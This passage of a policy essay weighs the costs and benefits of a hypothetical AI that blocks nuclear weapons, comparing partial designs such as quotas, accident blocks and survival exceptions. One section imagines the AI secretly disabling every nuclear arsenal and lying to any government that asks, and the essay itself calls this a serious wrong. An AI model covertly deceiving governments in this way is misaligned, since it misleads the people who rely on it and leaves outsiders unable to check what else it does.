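Williams and colleagues report forecasts from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which 169 people made predictions about catastrophes. One question was how likely nuclear weapons were to reduce the human population by at least a tenth, which means about 800 million deaths. The median forecast among 12 nuclear specialists was 8 per cent by 2100, or about 0.11 per cent a year. Among 88 superforecasters it was 4 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent a year. With a toll of 800 million, the specialists' median implies 880,000 expected deaths a year and a break-even rise of about 1.3 points, while the superforecasters' median implies 400,000 deaths a year and about 0.6 points. These are minimum estimates because they leave out any deaths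 beyond 800 million and all nuclear wars that would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

Across the two surveys, superforecasters gave about the same yearly chance to a nuclear war that kills 800 million people as to one that kills 10 million, although the smaller war should be more likely. The surveys asked different people at different times, but the mismatch suggests that none of these numbers should be treated as precise.

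Older surveys produced higher figures for less severe events. In 1997, 11 experts put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within fifty years at 29 per cent, or 0.68 per cent a year. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the chance of any nuclear attack in the next ten years, and their median answer was 20 per cent. No attack came, but this is weak evidence against their estimate, which implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, which its forecasters thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

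There are good reasons to distrust these forecasts. Nobody can test forecasts of nuclear war against a long record of such wars, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about much shorter periods. Most of the people whom Williams and colleagues surveyed lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Confident experts have also been badly wrong before. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalled that nobody seemed to find it extravagant when the novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals.

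The forecasts also depend on opinions about deterrence. Participants who gave low estimates in the 2024 survey often did so because they thought deterrence worked well. Someone who believes this will expect the AI to prevent very little nuclear war and to remove an important restraint on conventional war, whereas someone who thinks deterrence is mostly luck will expect it to prevent a lot of nuclear war and cause little conventional war. People who disagree about deterrence will be very far apart on premise 5 because the same belief affects both sides of the calculation.

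The fall in nuclear risk might be smaller than these forecasts suggest because the AI might sometimes fail. Suppose that under the block the chance of great-power war is 1 per cent a year, a losing government tries to launch its weapons in half of those wars, and the block fails in one attempt out of ten. The yearly chance of nuclear war is then 0.05 per cent, the same as the median superforecaster's 2024 estimate without any AI.

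The other reason is that governments could reduce the risk in ways that would endanger fewer lives. The median expert thought that a secure communications network for leaders would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, and that reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental launch would cut it by 20 per cent. Adopting these and four further policies would cut the risk by about half, which would leave the AI only half as much nuclear war to prevent. But the experts put the chance of adoption at only 15 per cent for each of the first two, so it would be a mistake to count on this.

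### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Blast, fire and radiation could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, depending on the war. Fetter's figure of 60 to 100 million for one country's losses implies perhaps 120 to 200 million if the United States and Russia both suffered attacks of that size. Billions could die only if the war also caused a famine far from the fighting.

Soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. In 2022 a group of climate and agricultural scientists estimated what this would do to the world's food. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many calories each country would have left. The table shows three of their scenarios.

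| War | Warheads used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 (15 kilotons each) | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 250 (100 kilotons each) | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| Russia, and the United States and its allies | 4,400 (100 kilotons each) | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Some of the scenarios are larger than today's arsenals allow. The largest would take more warheads than all nine nuclear states now have deployed. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them and would be unlikely to drop 250 of them on each other's cities.

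The famine figures also depend on what the survivors do. The scientists assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. In their most optimistic alternative, people eat all of the feed crops, waste nothing and share food equally across the world. Everyone would then have enough food even after an India-Pakistan war with 500 large warheads, which leaves 2.5 billion people without food in the main estimate. Nobody expects such perfect sharing, but many of the deaths in the larger India-Pakistan wars would come from a failure to distribute food, and governments could prepare for that.

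The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee suggested smaller wars for scientists to model, with 2,000, 400 or 150 warheads, or a single one, and assumed that countries would keep about half of their stockpiles in reserve. The committee did no modelling and gave no death toll, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It found important unknowns at every stage, including how much of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise, how quickly rain would remove it and how societies would respond. Errors accumulate because each stage depends on the one before, and the committee concluded that no one can yet give precise outcomes for any particular war.

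The main scientific dispute is about how much smoke from a nuclear war would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot there would cool the whole planet. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly think that much soot could get there, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly argued that severe cooling is unlikely. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their conclusions, though he accepts that some criticisms of the famine research are reasonable. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

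Even a sceptic who gives the famine research only a small chance of being right should let it affect the break-even calculation a good deal. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 150 million people directly and has a one-in-five chance of starving another 2 billion. The expected toll is 150 million + 0.2 × 2 billion = 550 million. At the experts' yearly risk of 0.25 per cent, the AI would prevent about 1.4 million expected deaths a year, and the break-even rise is about 2 points. If famine were impossible, it would be about half a point.

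The prospect of famine might also make nuclear war less likely, because even an unanswered first strike could ruin the attacker's own harvests. Some scientists call this "self-assured destruction". Leaders who believed it would be less willing to order a large attack, but their belief would not prevent false alarms.

### How many people a great-power war would kill

The figure of 70 million deaths in the examples for the next great-power war is close to the toll of the Second World War, which killed about 80 million people. Most great-power wars killed far fewer. The First World War killed perhaps 17 million people, and the five other wars between great powers from 1815 to 1945 together killed one or two million. The average for all seven is about 14 million. The Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, killed two to three million people, most of them Koreans.

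Using the average of 14 million deaths per war would make the AI look much better, because the break-even rise in the low-risk case would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.14. But that average depends almost entirely on the Second World War. Great-power wars killed about 750,000 people a year over those 130 years, and without the Second World War the figure would be about 140,000. The world also has far more people now. If a war today killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War did, about 290 million people would die. Adjusting all seven wars for population growth gives about 2.9 million deaths a year. This may be too high, since medicine is better and rich countries can move food quickly, but a larger population does expose more people to any war.

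These historical rates give a rough test of premise 5. If nuclear weapons were the only thing that had changed since 1945, a complete block would bring back great-power war at its old rate and add between 750,000 and 2.9 million deaths a year. Based on the 2022 forecasts, the block would prevent at least 400,000 deaths a year using the superforecasters' figure, or 880,000 using the specialists'. The AI would then probably cause more deaths than it prevented, unless a typical nuclear war would kill several times more than a tenth of humanity.

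But most people who credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace think other changes have helped too. If the block brought back only a fifth of the old rate of war, it would add between 150,000 and 580,000 deaths a year. If the specialists' estimate of nuclear risk is right, the AI would save lives on balance even at the top of that range. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, it would save lives on balance at the bottom of the range but cause more deaths than it prevented at the top.

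Premise 5 is therefore weaker than the worry about the AI suggests, though far from refuted. It holds only if great-power war returns at close to its old rate, the chance of nuclear war is very low, or future conventional wars are unusually deadly.

### Weapons the AI would not block

A future war without nuclear weapons could be deadlier than anything in those records, because any world that can build a blocking AI will also have advanced AI for fighting wars. Biological weapons are the greatest concern. A war that includes them is not strictly conventional, but if it happens because nuclear deterrence has gone, its deaths should count against the block, as deaths in a conventional war would.

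A contagious disease can spread beyond the battlefield. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which was natural, killed around 50 million people by common estimates. According to defectors, the Soviet Union made smallpox by the ton after signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and that treaty still has no system of inspections. A nuclear state can now threaten a nuclear response to a biological attack, but it could not do so under a complete block. A government facing conquest might also use disease as the deadliest weapon it had left.

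Even a small chance that a great-power war would include an engineered disease changes the result. Suppose nine such wars out of ten kill 70 million people each, and the tenth includes an engineered disease and kills 1 billion. The average toll is then 163 million, so the break-even rise falls from about 7 percentage points to 3 in the high-risk case, and from 0.14 points to 0.06 in the low-risk case.

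Biological warfare might well be rare, because a disease can spread back to the country that released it and works slowly, which makes it a poor way to stop an invasion. Germany had large stocks of nerve gas in the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield even as it lost. But in the same war Japan spread plague in China, where it had little fear of retaliation in kind. A state with a vaccine might also think itself safe.

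Drones are harder to judge. They already cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and factories could make millions of them. If software chose the targets, a government could kill a great many civilians without soldiers willing to do it. But drones can also be more accurate than the artillery and bombers they replace, which could save lives if commanders wanted to spare civilians. Most people who died in the Second World War were civilians, and many died from hunger, disease and massacre. How an army treats the people under its control could therefore matter more than what weapons it has.

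A cyberattack on electricity supplies would kill indirectly, by stopping water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries. Such attacks have so far done little damage compared with a world war. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. An attack that kept a large country without power for months could kill far more people, especially if bombing also destroyed the spare equipment. But engineers would be working throughout to restore power, so such an attack seems unlikely to kill as many people as a new contagious disease could.

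### If permanent collapse matters most

If only deaths count, a war that kills 5 billion people is five times as bad as one that kills 1 billion. Many philosophers think this leaves out the most important difference, which is whether humanity recovers. If civilisation never recovered, the loss would include everything later generations would have done and enjoyed. On this view, the AI is worth having if it lowers the chance of permanent collapse or extinction, even if it increases the number of war deaths.

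The calculation has the same form as before. Let a be the chance that a nuclear war leads to permanent collapse, and b the chance that a great-power war without nuclear weapons does. The break-even rise in the chance of great-power war is

(fall in the yearly chance of nuclear war) × a / b.

Suppose the AI removes a nuclear risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a is 1 per cent and b is 0.01 per cent. The annual chance of great-power war could then rise by 10 percentage points before the AI made permanent collapse more likely. When we counted deaths instead, removing the same nuclear risk allowed a rise of only 0.14 points. The limits differ because a war like the Second World War would kill many people but is very unlikely to end civilisation. The economies of Europe and Japan were growing quickly again within ten years of 1945.

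These values for a and b are guesses. Even the largest famine in the 2022 estimates would leave about a billion people alive, and Australia and New Zealand might be able to feed most of their populations. Nuclear war therefore seems unlikely to cause extinction, but nobody knows whether a billion survivors, most of them poor and hungry, could rebuild an industrial economy. If they almost certainly could, a is very small and the AI does less to protect the distant future.

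Biological weapons could reverse the result. If one great-power war in a hundred led to permanent collapse through an engineered disease, b would be 1 per cent, the same as a, and the break-even rise would be only 0.1 points. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity should therefore worry more about whether any great power would release such a disease after the block than about the scale of conventional fighting.

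Conquest could also do permanent damage without killing everyone. Under a complete block, a country with a large enough lead in conventional forces could eventually rule the world. If its government were cruel and used advanced AI to make rebellion impossible, it might stay in power indefinitely. Bostrom and others count that as an existential catastrophe, even if few people die.

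## Partial blocks that leave some deterrence in place

The harms that could outweigh the benefits of a block, such as new great-power wars and permanent conquest, would come from losing nuclear deterrence completely. An AI could instead block only some nuclear uses. Its builders would aim to prevent most nuclear deaths while leaving enough of a nuclear threat to deter invaders.

### How much of the threat the AI can remove

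The simplest partial block is a lottery. Whenever a government tries to use nuclear weapons, the AI blocks the whole attempt with a fixed probability, s, and otherwise stands aside. In the earlier example of a decision to attack, a government expected to gain 30 from a conventional war, and a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear loss of 1,000 was enough to deter it. Under the lottery, it still holds back as long as

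0.05 × (1 − s) × 1,000 > 30,

which means that s must be below 40 per cent. If the nuclear loss is 10,000, deterrence survives until the AI stops 94 per cent of uses.

The two limits differ because the second attacker expects a nuclear loss far larger than is needed to deter it. Deterring either attacker takes an expected loss of just over 30. The expected loss today is 50 in the first case and 500 in the second, so the AI can remove nearly 20 or nearly 470 of it and still leave the attacker deterred. A partial block therefore helps only where today's threat exceeds what deterrence needs, because any reduction in a barely sufficient threat invites an attack.

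A block that is slightly too strong can be worse than no block. If the nuclear loss is 1,000 and the AI stops half of all uses, the government invades and the war has a 2.5 per cent chance of turning nuclear. Without the AI, the government would not have invaded, so that dispute would have posed no nuclear danger. A complete block would also have prevented nuclear use, though the government would still have invaded.

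Nobody would know where to set s, because governments do not disclose how much they value their neighbours' territory. An attacker that valued the same territory at 120 instead of 100 would expect to gain 44 from a conventional war, and deterrence would then fail if the AI stopped more than 12 per cent of uses. A setting that was safe for one pair of rivals could therefore lead to war between another. The lottery also does not limit the size of the nuclear wars it lets through. An AI that stopped 94 per cent of uses could still allow an all-out exchange between Russia and the United States.

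### Accidents and false alarms

A more natural design would stop only the launches that no government really wants. The AI would block accidental launches, which nobody orders, and unauthorised launches, which somebody orders without the authority to. It would also block mistaken launches, which a leader orders in the false belief that an enemy attack is under way. It would allow any other deliberate use, including first use.

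An AI would need little judgement to stop accidental and unauthorised launches. *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017) describes how an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007 with nuclear cruise missiles on its wings. The crew did not know they were carrying nuclear weapons, and the base took 36 hours to notice that the weapons were missing. An AI could catch lapses like this by tracking every weapon and checking that each order came from the right person.

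Mistaken launches are much harder to identify, as the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows. A new satellite system detected what appeared to be one incoming American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm because it resembled the glare of rocket engines.

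If Petrov had reported the false alarm as a real attack, the Soviet leader might have ordered a launch. The order would have been authorised and carried the right codes. To recognise it as a mistake, the AI would have had to know that no American missiles were in the air. An AI that could block weapons all over the world would probably know that, but it would also have to know why the leader gave the order, because this design allows a deliberate first strike.

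The AI could require a reason with every launch order. A leader who believed that missiles were coming would have no motive to lie, at least until the AI told him that no missiles were coming. He would then have to decide whether to trust the AI. If he thought the Americans had tampered with it, he could repeat the order and give a deliberate first strike as the reason.

A waiting period would be simpler. Missiles from American silos take about half an hour to reach Russia, so if the AI had held every order for 40 minutes, the Soviet leader would have seen that nothing had landed. In a real attack, a country could lose its silos during the delay, but it could still retaliate if it had submarines at sea. India and Pakistan could manage with a much shorter delay, because missiles fired by either country need only a few minutes to reach the other.

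This design would leave deliberate nuclear threats intact, but it would weaken Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", which depends on the danger of losing control. Suppose three of the five percentage points of nuclear risk in the attack example come from accidents and false alarms. Removing them leaves a 2 per cent risk, which is too little to deter an attacker facing a loss of 1,000 but more than enough to deter one facing a loss of 10,000. The great powers look more like the second case, since their arsenals could destroy each other's societies.

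Nobody can measure how much of today's deterrence comes from the danger of accidents. Reppy and Kelleher report the scholar Benoît Pelopidas's argument that Schelling made nuclear danger look more controllable than it is by confusing risk, which people can estimate and manage, with chance, which they cannot. If Pelopidas is right, a government that keeps the danger of accidents because it deters is relying on something it can neither measure nor adjust. Keeping that danger seems a poor reason to reject an AI that would have made 1983 safer.

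### Blocking only first use

Another design would stop first use but permit retaliation. The AI would block any nuclear weapon that would be the first to explode in a conflict, and would not interfere once one had exploded. If the AI reliably stopped first use, this design would have the same effect as a complete block. Every state would keep its second strike but could never use it, because there would never be a first nuclear explosion.

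An essay in The New York Review of Books made the same point about a no-first-use pledge that four former American officials, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, proposed in 1982. The essay argued that if nobody uses nuclear weapons first, nobody will ever use them, so the word "first" is superfluous. It dismissed the pledge mainly because nobody could enforce it, a problem the AI would solve. The essay also pointed out that the four officials wanted stronger conventional forces in Europe to go with the pledge, which suggests that the threat of first use had been helping to prevent a conventional war.

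Enforcement would stop Pakistan from using nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion. Suppose Indian armoured divisions cross the border after a terrorist attack, the Pakistani army falls back, and its commanders order short-range nuclear missiles fired at the tanks. The AI blocks the missiles because no nuclear weapon has yet exploded, and India keeps advancing with conventional weapons. Pakistan may still use its arsenal of about 170 warheads to retaliate for a nuclear attack, but India does not need to make one.

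The AI could treat a blocked attempt as a first use and allow retaliation for it, but that would make things worse. If the AI blocked a Pakistani nuclear strike, India would be allowed to destroy Pakistani cities despite having suffered no nuclear damage.

The right to retaliate would matter only if the AI sometimes failed. A state that got a weapon past it would then face nuclear retaliation, which would discourage states from trying. This is a small advantage over a complete block. The right to retaliate would not help a country facing a stronger army, and a ban on first use would restrict some countries more than others, because India and China have already pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan, Russia and NATO have not.

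### An exception for survival

To protect a country in Pakistan's position, the AI could permit first use only when a state's survival is at stake. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide about extreme self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake" (quoted in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*). The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the President's casting vote carried it. An AI with this exception would therefore allow something that the court had not declared lawful.

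In principle, the exception would deter conquest while allowing the AI to stop nuclear use in smaller wars. Whether this works depends on who decides that the state's survival is at stake. If the threatened state decides, it can claim the exception whenever it is losing, and the AI blocks very little. If the United Nations Security Council decides, each of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, has a veto, and the war may be over before they vote. If the AI decides, it has to predict how the war will end, and a government that believes it is about to be destroyed has to accept that prediction.

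Israel faced such a judgement on 7 October 1973, the second day of a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria. Syrian tanks had broken through on the Golan Heights, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for the country's existence. According to a later Israeli account, he suggested preparing nuclear weapons for a demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Within a week Israeli troops had advanced into Syria. Dayan and Meir had much the same information but apparently disagreed about how close Israel was to needing its last resort. An AI might have predicted the recovery and blocked a launch, but if that prediction had been wrong, Israel would have had no second chance.

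An invader could also stay below the threshold by seizing one province, then waiting several years before taking the next. No single step would threaten the victim's survival, but together they would. Keeping the threshold vague would make this harder to plan, but it would also leave the victim unsure whether its weapons would work.

The exception would also fail to cover many of the nuclear uses that governments are most likely to consider. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes hundreds of simulations in which a language model worked through future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. First use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, at a point Keay calls "critical but not existential". Tabletop exercises with people had similar results. The evidence is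 limited, because Keay gave the model doctrine and wargaming material that may have shaped its answers, and he studied only American strategy. But it fits the history of extended deterrence. Losing Estonia would not threaten the survival of the United States, and Estonia has no nuclear weapons of its own, so the exception would protect American allies like Estonia only if it also covered threats to an ally's survival.

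A rule about place would be easier to apply than a rule about survival, because the AI would need to know only where each weapon was going to explode. It could let a state use nuclear weapons only on its own soil, against foreign troops. Pakistan could fire at Indian tanks once they had crossed the border, for example. This would preserve deterrence by denial but not by punishment. The defender would be bombing its own land, and the rule would fail where states disagree about the border, as they do in Kashmir and in the Ukrainian regions that Russia claims to have annexed.

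Even a state that is truly about to be destroyed might do too much harm to others by defending itself. In the 1996 case, Shahabuddeen asked in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* how to reconcile a state's need to defend itself with the need to protect the human species, and which should give way if both could not be met. The survival exception does not settle this, because it limits when a state may use nuclear weapons but not how many.

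### A quota of warheads

The AI could answer Shahabuddeen by letting each nuclear state explode only a few warheads, enough to deter an attack but too few to cause a global famine. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) has a similar aim in calling for "accountable deterrents" that would be compatible with international law and human survival.

Strategists do not agree on what counts as a low number. Reppy and Kelleher mention proposals for 1,000 or 500 warheads each for the United States and Russia, and they begin their own analysis at 500 because mutual assured destruction would still hold at that level. They also cite a 2004 poll, taken when the United States had about 8,500 warheads, in which the median American guessed that the country had 200 and considered that more than enough for deterrence.

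All those numbers are too high to rule out famine. In the smallest war in the famine estimates given earlier, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each left 255 million people without food. Even with a quota of ten warheads per state, two states that each exploded ten modern warheads of 100 kilotons would release 2,000 kilotons, more than the 1,500 in that war. The AI would therefore have to limit explosive power as well as numbers. If the quota were ten warheads of 15 kilotons, two states could release 300 kilotons between them, and all nine nuclear states could release 1,350.

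Ten small warheads could still kill about 2.7 million people directly if they hit cities as crowded as those in the famine study, where 100 warheads kill 27 million. Few governments would accept that many deaths in exchange for a province. In the attack example, a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war deters the attacker as long as its loss in that war would be above 600. If its loss in an all-out war would be 10,000, the quota could reduce that loss by nearly 94 per cent and still deter the attack.

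The quota is a much better way to allow the same percentage than the lottery. The lottery makes nuclear wars rarer but no smaller, while the quota makes every nuclear war smaller and so removes the cases in which billions of people might starve. Someone who cares most about preventing permanent collapse should strongly prefer the quota.

An AI could also avoid a danger of ordinary disarmament to low numbers. If two rivals had only ten warheads each, one of them might destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. The AI would leave the arsenals in place and limit only how many warheads could explode. An attacker with a quota of ten could destroy at most ten of America's 400 missiles in their silos, leaving the United States with more than enough to use its own quota. A surprise nuclear attack would therefore achieve very little. But the quota would not cover conventional weapons,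 and Reppy and Kelleher expect advanced ones to matter more as nuclear numbers fall.

Missile defences are a problem for any small force. Reppy and Kelleher report George Lewis's argument that defences could threaten the ability to retaliate once the largest powers went below about 500 warheads. A defence that could stop ten missiles would make a quota of ten launches useless, so the AI would have to count explosions instead. It would let a state keep firing until ten warheads had reached their targets, then stop any others in flight.

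Under the quota, if Pakistan fired all ten of its warheads at Indian tanks, it would have none left to deter India from using ten warheads on Pakistani cities. If it saved them for Indian cities, the tanks would keep advancing unless India believed that Pakistan would destroy a city over a conventional invasion. Pakistan could also fire two or three at the tanks and keep the rest, which might be enough to frighten India into stopping. Its position would be weaker than it is today but much stronger than under a complete block.

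Equal national quotas would favour alliances with several nuclear members. The United States, Britain and France would have thirty warheads between them against Russia's ten. States without nuclear weapons might also want a quota. Reppy and Kelleher warn that acquiring nuclear weapons may look more attractive when the gap between large and small arsenals is narrower. Under the quota, South Korea would need only ten warheads to match China. The AI could refuse to recognise new nuclear states, but that would make permanent a privilege that many non-nuclear states already resent.

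Inkstick's *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent* argues for a small force that could only retaliate, with a no-first-use pledge. A state could build such a force without any AI, but the AI would hold every other state to the same limit, so that none had to worry about a rival's hidden warheads.

### A block that nobody knows about

The AI could also stop every nuclear use in secret, so that would-be invaders still feared weapons that no longer worked. If the secret held, this design would offer more than any other, because nuclear war would be impossible and the chance of conventional war would stay the same as now.

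Kavka (1978) notes in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that a government that bluffs about retaliation has to worry about leaks and espionage. A secret block has an advantage over an ordinary bluff because the leaders making the threats would believe them, so spies in the Kremlin or the White House would find only people who expected their missiles to work. The secret could still leak through the people who built or maintained the AI, or through engineers who noticed something odd in a weapon. The AI would also have to let routine missile tests succeed, which would require telling them apart from real attacks every time.

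Even a well-kept secret may not last long enough. A secret with a 2 per cent chance of exposure each year has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, during the Second World War, and the public did not learn until the 1970s that they had read German messages. But one of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

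A leak to a single government could be more dangerous than a public one. That government would know that nobody could retaliate against it with nuclear weapons, while its neighbours still relied on theirs and kept their armies small. It could take its time preparing an invasion. If everyone learned the secret at once, the weaker states could at least start looking for allies.

The first failed launch might not expose the AI. A government losing a war might order a strike, find that it had failed, and keep the failure secret, because admitting it would destroy whatever deterrence the government had left. It might suspect that its enemy had sabotaged the missiles and conclude that it alone was disarmed. It would then probably surrender or bluff. If the missiles failed in flight, however, every country with warning satellites would see it. Governments would hurry to test their own weapons and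 find that they did not work either. Conventional deterrence takes years to build, and the states that had relied most on nuclear weapons would have to start building it during a crisis.

The deception would also be a serious wrong in itself. The builders would be secretly taking away the main defence of nine states, while letting those states and their allies make plans that depended on it. Citizens would pay for submarines whose missiles could not work. The AI would have to lie to any government that asked, so outsiders would find it very hard to check what else it was doing. Many people would forgive the lie if a launch failed and millions of lives were saved, but a country that lost a conventional war because it had trusted its missiles would have good reason not to.

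### Weapons that states could rebuild

Some supporters of disarmament have tried to keep deterrence without usable weapons. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea to a 1946 American report, which proposed putting nuclear plants under an international authority and spreading them among the major countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory to make bombs, the others could seize theirs.

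Jonathan Schell developed this into "weaponless deterrence" in his book *The Abolition* (1984). States would dismantle their weapons but stay ready to build new ones, so any state that cheated would soon face rivals with bombs of their own. As Ford quotes him, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (Mazarr, 1995) gave a related proposal its name. In the version Ford describes, states would keep the parts of their weapons separate, for example by storing warheads away from missiles, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

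Critics doubted that states could rebuild in time. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, a reader defended Schell's hope that a country could rearm in about a month, and the British scientist Solly Zuckerman replied that this was impossible for a country that had given up all its weapons. Schelling later estimated that an experienced country would need only a few weeks.

Under a complete block, it would not matter who was right, because a virtual arsenal deters through the possibility that a state could eventually use the weapons it rebuilt, and the AI would stop those weapons too. Schell's *The Power of Abolition* accepts that if a great power broke a disarmament agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. The AI would remove that remedy and any reason to cheat. But virtual arsenals could not deter a conventional invasion either, so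 they would not fill the gap in deterrence that a complete block leaves.

The delay in Schell's scheme could take another form. The AI could block every nuclear use but let a state under invasion start a countdown of, say, thirty days, after which it would lift the block for both sides. Because the weapons would already exist, nobody would have to race to rebuild them. An invader would know that it had a month to win or withdraw. This might discourage long wars of conquest, but it would reward speed. Germany took about six weeks to defeat France in 1940, and an invader with a thirty-day limit would try hard to be faster.

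### Whether the AI should let a retaliatory strike through

Under a lottery, a quota or an exception, the AI would sometimes have to let nuclear weapons kill people it could have saved. Suppose one country has used its quota against another's cities, and a surviving submarine from the attacked country is about to do the same in return. The retaliation would kill millions of people who had no part in the decision, and it would bring nobody back. The AI could stop the missiles, but if governments had known that it would, the threat of retaliation would not have deterred anyone.

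Kavka examined the same conflict from the point of view of a government. He imagined a country that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although it knows that retaliation would be wrong if the attack came. In his definition of such a situation, the intention must be very likely to work, and the threatened harm must be no more than roughly as great as the harm it prevents. He drew three paradoxical conclusions:

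- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A fully rational and good person cannot form that intention, because such a person does not intend to do what there are conclusive reasons not to do.
- It can therefore be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves, so that they become willing to retaliate.

The second of these conclusions would apply to an AI that decided each case on its merits. It would stop every retaliatory strike, governments would foresee this, and the partial block would become complete. To prevent that, the builders would have to give the AI a rule that it would follow even when doing so caused great harm. They would deliberately make it less humane than they could, much as Kavka's good people corrupt themselves.

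One defence of the builders is that the AI would leave the decision to retaliate with human leaders, where it is now, rather than retaliating itself. A partial block would also preserve a deterrent described in the New York Review essay on no-first-use, which is that an attacker can never be sure whether the survivors of a devastating attack would retaliate.

Kavka's argument applies to a country that can protect itself only by threatening retaliation. This defence is weaker for an AI that can stop nuclear weapons, because it could stop the first attack. The threat would then serve only to prevent conventional war, and the harm threatened might be far greater than the harm prevented. Killing hundreds of millions of people would be a disproportionate way to prevent the loss of a province. A quota of ten small warheads might be proportionate if it prevented a great-power war that would kill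 tens of millions. Kavka's reasoning therefore gives some support to the quota but very little to a lottery that lets all-out attacks through.

Some philosophers argue that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it involves a conditional intention to do something immoral. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan rejects this argument but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence. The secret block would meet part of the objection, since leaders could never carry out the retaliation they intended. But they would still intend it, and the builders would have added a deception.

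The accident block and the quota have the most to recommend them, and one AI could do both.

| Design | What it still deters | Hard case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a share of uses | Invasion, if today's threat is larger than necessary | A more determined attacker invades, and the war may turn nuclear | Nobody knows what share is safe |
| Stop accidents, false alarms and unauthorised launches | Nuclear attack and invasion, through deliberate threats | In 1983, a 40-minute delay would have exposed the false alarm | Conventional war becomes less frightening |
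| Stop first use only | Attempts to get a weapon past the AI | Indian tanks keep advancing into Pakistan | Same effect as a complete block if it works |
| Allow use for survival | Outright conquest of a nuclear state | In 1973, Israel's own leaders apparently disagreed about the danger | No judge that all sides would trust |
| Allow a few small warheads | Nuclear attack and probably major invasion | Pakistan must choose between stopping tanks and deterring a nuclear strike | Favours alliances and tempts new states to arm |
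| Stop every use secretly | Everything deterred today, until somebody finds out | A launch fails in flight and exposes the AI in the middle of a war | Deceives every government |

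## Replacing nuclear deterrence with other protection against invasion

Partial blocks protect states from invasion by leaving some nuclear weapons usable. Under a complete block, a threatened state would need another kind of protection, but premise 4 is that nothing would replace nuclear threats.

Suppose a large state wants to conquer a smaller neighbour. The neighbour used to rely on nuclear weapons, its own or an ally's, but the AI now blocks all nuclear weapons. As in the earlier decision to attack, the large state values victory at 100, has a 70 per cent chance of winning and would lose 40 in the fighting, so it expects to gain 30. A substitute for nuclear deterrence has to remove that gain or give the large state something it prefers to war.

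### Stronger conventional defences

The small state could start by making the invasion harder. If better defences cut the large state's chance of winning to 50 per cent and raised its losses to 55, it would expect to lose 5 by invading. Conventional forces can also deter by punishment, as Holmes (1987) notes in *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, a Heritage Foundation paper in favour of missile defences. For example, the small state might send drones against the large state's oil refineries, as Ukraine has done to Russia.

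Conventional threats are also easier to believe than nuclear ones. BASIC (2018), a British-American security think tank, argues in a case for a treaty banning nuclear weapons that conventional force deters would-be nuclear states more credibly because governments are much more likely to use it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling draws a rough line at the national border. A state hardly needs to say that it will defend its own territory, but it has to persuade others that it will fight abroad. A small state that can defend itself therefore avoids the main weakness of extended deterrence. But invaders sometimes doubt even this threat. The Russian troops who advanced on Kyiv in February 2022 apparently expected little resistance.

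Holmes argues that defences also deter by creating uncertainty. Nobody can calculate exactly how a battle against an active enemy will go, and military planners normally assume the worst. Waltz drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty lets leaders hope for a quick victory with few losses. Both could be right, because the same defences may deter a cautious general but not a reckless leader. In late 1939, many of Germany's senior generals expected an attack on France to fail, but Hitler insisted on it anyway.

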